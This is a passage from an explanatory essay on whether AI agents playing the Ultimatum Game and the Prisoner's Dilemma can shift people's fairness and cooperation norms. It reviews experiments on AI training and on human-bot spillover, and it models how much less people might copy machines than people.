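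In the first experiment, the 110 people training an AI expected to meet it in a later session. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the 103 people in the control group, by about 0.36 standard deviations (calculated from the reported test). They may have hoped for better offers later. In the second experiment, one group trained an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected low offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

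People sacrificed less than a cent on average by rejecting a $3 offer, because the offer was worth at most 15 cents in real money and only one of the 24 rounds counted. The webcam icon may also have made people feel watched, and the control group didn't see it. A better comparison would show everyone the icon and change only what the choices were for.

The change lasted after the training ended. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments of the same kind and invited participants back to play again, this time telling them that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI still behaved differently from those who had not, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. In *Humans change their own behavior when training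 AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool says that the task may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without participants thinking about the AI's future.

In the 2024 experiments the AI in training would be a proposer, so rejecting low offers could teach it to be generous. In three further experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) instead had people train an AI receiver that would later respond to their own proposals or to other people's. Participants still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting low offers would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. This looks more like intuition than calculation. People who supply such training data may therefore produce strict AI receivers like those in Song's model.

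The participants weren't copying an agent, since they didn't see a strict one and no agent earned more than they did. A short instruction was enough to make them stricter, whereas in the model, this shift takes a number of agents and many rounds of comparison. Telling people that an AI learns from their choices might therefore support a fairness norm without adding any agents to the group, at least while the stakes are small.

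### Whether behaviour carries over from machines to people

No experiment seems to have mixed fixed AI agents into a group of people playing the Ultimatum Game and tested whether the people adopt the agents' standard towards one another. Winter and Zamir came closest, using programs, but according to Benndorf and colleagues the participants had little or no information that they were facing programs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that vary the proportion of AI agents as a design for future research.

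The best evidence from another game comes from *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025). In two experiments, 4,171 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner, then ten more with a new partner, who was a real person. The researchers told participants that the first partner was either a bot or a human. The first partner was always a program, so the researchers could change the label without changing the behaviour. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat (repeating the other player's last move).

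In the second experiment, the odds that people cooperated with the new partner were initially 1.6 times as high after a partner who always cooperated as after one who chose at random, and 1.9 times as high after a tit-for-tat partner. The researchers found no significant evidence that these effects were weaker when people believed the partner was a bot. This gives some support to the assumption that people learn from machines as readily as from people, although not finding a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

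But having a bot as a partner also reduced later cooperation, whatever the bot did. In the second experiment, it multiplied the odds of cooperating later by 0.74, and lower empathy for the bot explained part of this. If the two effects multiply, as in the researchers' best-fitting model, the odds were only about 1.2 times as high after a bot that always cooperated as after a human who chose at random. These figures control for how participants behaved with the earlier partner, so they exclude any influence the partner had by changing that behaviour.

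The gains also faded in the second experiment. The benefit of having had a partner who always cooperated was gone by the third round with the new partner, and the benefit of having had one who played tit for tat was gone by the fifth. The harm from a partner who always defected appeared gradually and then lasted. The gains did not fade in the first experiment, where both members of each new pair had previously met the same kind of partner and so could reinforce each other. There would be some of this reinforcement in a mixed population, because many people would have met the same agents.

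It is unclear which of these programs a strict AI receiver resembles. Like tit for tat, it rewards good treatment and punishes bad. But a proposer who makes a low offer and gets nothing might conclude that low offers fail, or might remember an uncooperative machine and treat the next person worse.

In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,425 people. People who had received an unfair share from an AI were less willing to punish an unfair person afterwards than people who had received the same treatment from a human. They blamed the AI less than the others blamed the human, and this reduced their desire to punish the next unfair person. The effect appeared even when the two unfair acts took place in different contexts.

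So there is also a risk that low offers from Discriminatory agents will make lenient people more tolerant of low offers from other people. The experiments compare unfair AI with unfair humans, so they don't show whether fair AI would have the opposite effect.

### If people copy machines less than people

Suppose people choose an AI agent as a role model w times as often as they choose a person. With w = 1 they make no distinction, and with w = 0 they never copy an agent. In Song and colleagues' copying formula, M agents then count as wM role models. A human proposer's earnings don't depend on w, because a rejected offer earns nothing whether a machine or a person rejects it.

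With 100 lenient human receivers, low offers from everyone and the usual payoffs, the number of strict people now tends towards wM / (exp(0.1β) − 1). Together with the agents, they reach the break-even share of 44.4% when

M = 400 / (5 + 9w / (exp(0.1β) − 1)).

The table gives the number of AI receivers this requires, rounded up.

| Copying weight w | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
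| 1 | 1 | 5 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 53 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 30 | 73 | 80 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The number of agents needed never rises above 80, because 80 agents are enough to make low offers unprofitable on their own. At β = 1, cutting the weight people give to agents when copying to a tenth multiplies the number needed by six. At β = 100, reducing this weight makes no difference, because people hardly ever copy a strict agent that earns less than they do.

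AI proposers have no such limit, because they influence human proposers only by example. At β = 1, it took 14 AI proposers to make fair offers more likely than low offers to take over. With w = 0.1, it takes nearly 140, and with w = 0, no number is enough.

A low weight also slows the change among receivers after offers have become fair. With one AI receiver, half of the lenient people turned strict after about 140 decisions each. With w = 0.1, this takes about 1,400 decisions each. If people never copy the agents, slightly more than 80 agents can still keep human offers fair, but nothing leads human receivers to become strict, so proposers would go back to low offers soon after the agents left.

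No measurement of w seems to exist, but researchers could get one by adapting the experiment in which people learned fairness preferences from a Teacher. Half the participants would have a Teacher described as a person and half would have one described as an AI, and both Teachers would give identical responses. The ratio of the two groups' changes in their own rejections would be an estimate of w. To test whether the influence lasts, researchers could borrow the design of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, which gave 100 people a biased AI assistant for a classification task, took it away, and compared their later answers with those of 99 people who had never had it.

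### When proposers can recognise the agents

The limit of 80 depends on proposers making the same offer to everyone. If proposers can recognise strict agents, they can offer the agents half and still offer people a tenth. The agents' rejections then give proposers no reason to offer people more, however many agents there are.

But recognition would make the agents more attractive to copy. A strict agent would now earn 0.5, while a lenient person would earn 0.1 and a strict person nothing. People who compared earnings would often copy the agent, find that being strict earned them nothing, and become lenient again. At β = 100, this switching would keep about as many people strict as there were agents, so 45 agents would be enough to make fair offers to people worthwhile. That is well below 80, but it requires w = 1. With w = 0.1, it would take 445 agents. At β = 10, it would take 21 agents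 with w = 1 and 210 with w = 0.1.

Whether proposers can recognise an agent depends partly on how it communicates. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 people sets of decisions made by humans and by ChatGPT, and offered them a bonus for identifying ChatGPT's. Participants could tell the two apart only when the decisions came with written justifications. An undisclosed agent that just accepts or rejects offers would therefore be hard to recognise, while one that explains its reasons might be easier to identify. Disclosure may raise an agent's own earnings, as Cimpeanu and Stewart found in their model, but proposers would then also know which receivers they need to treat fairly.
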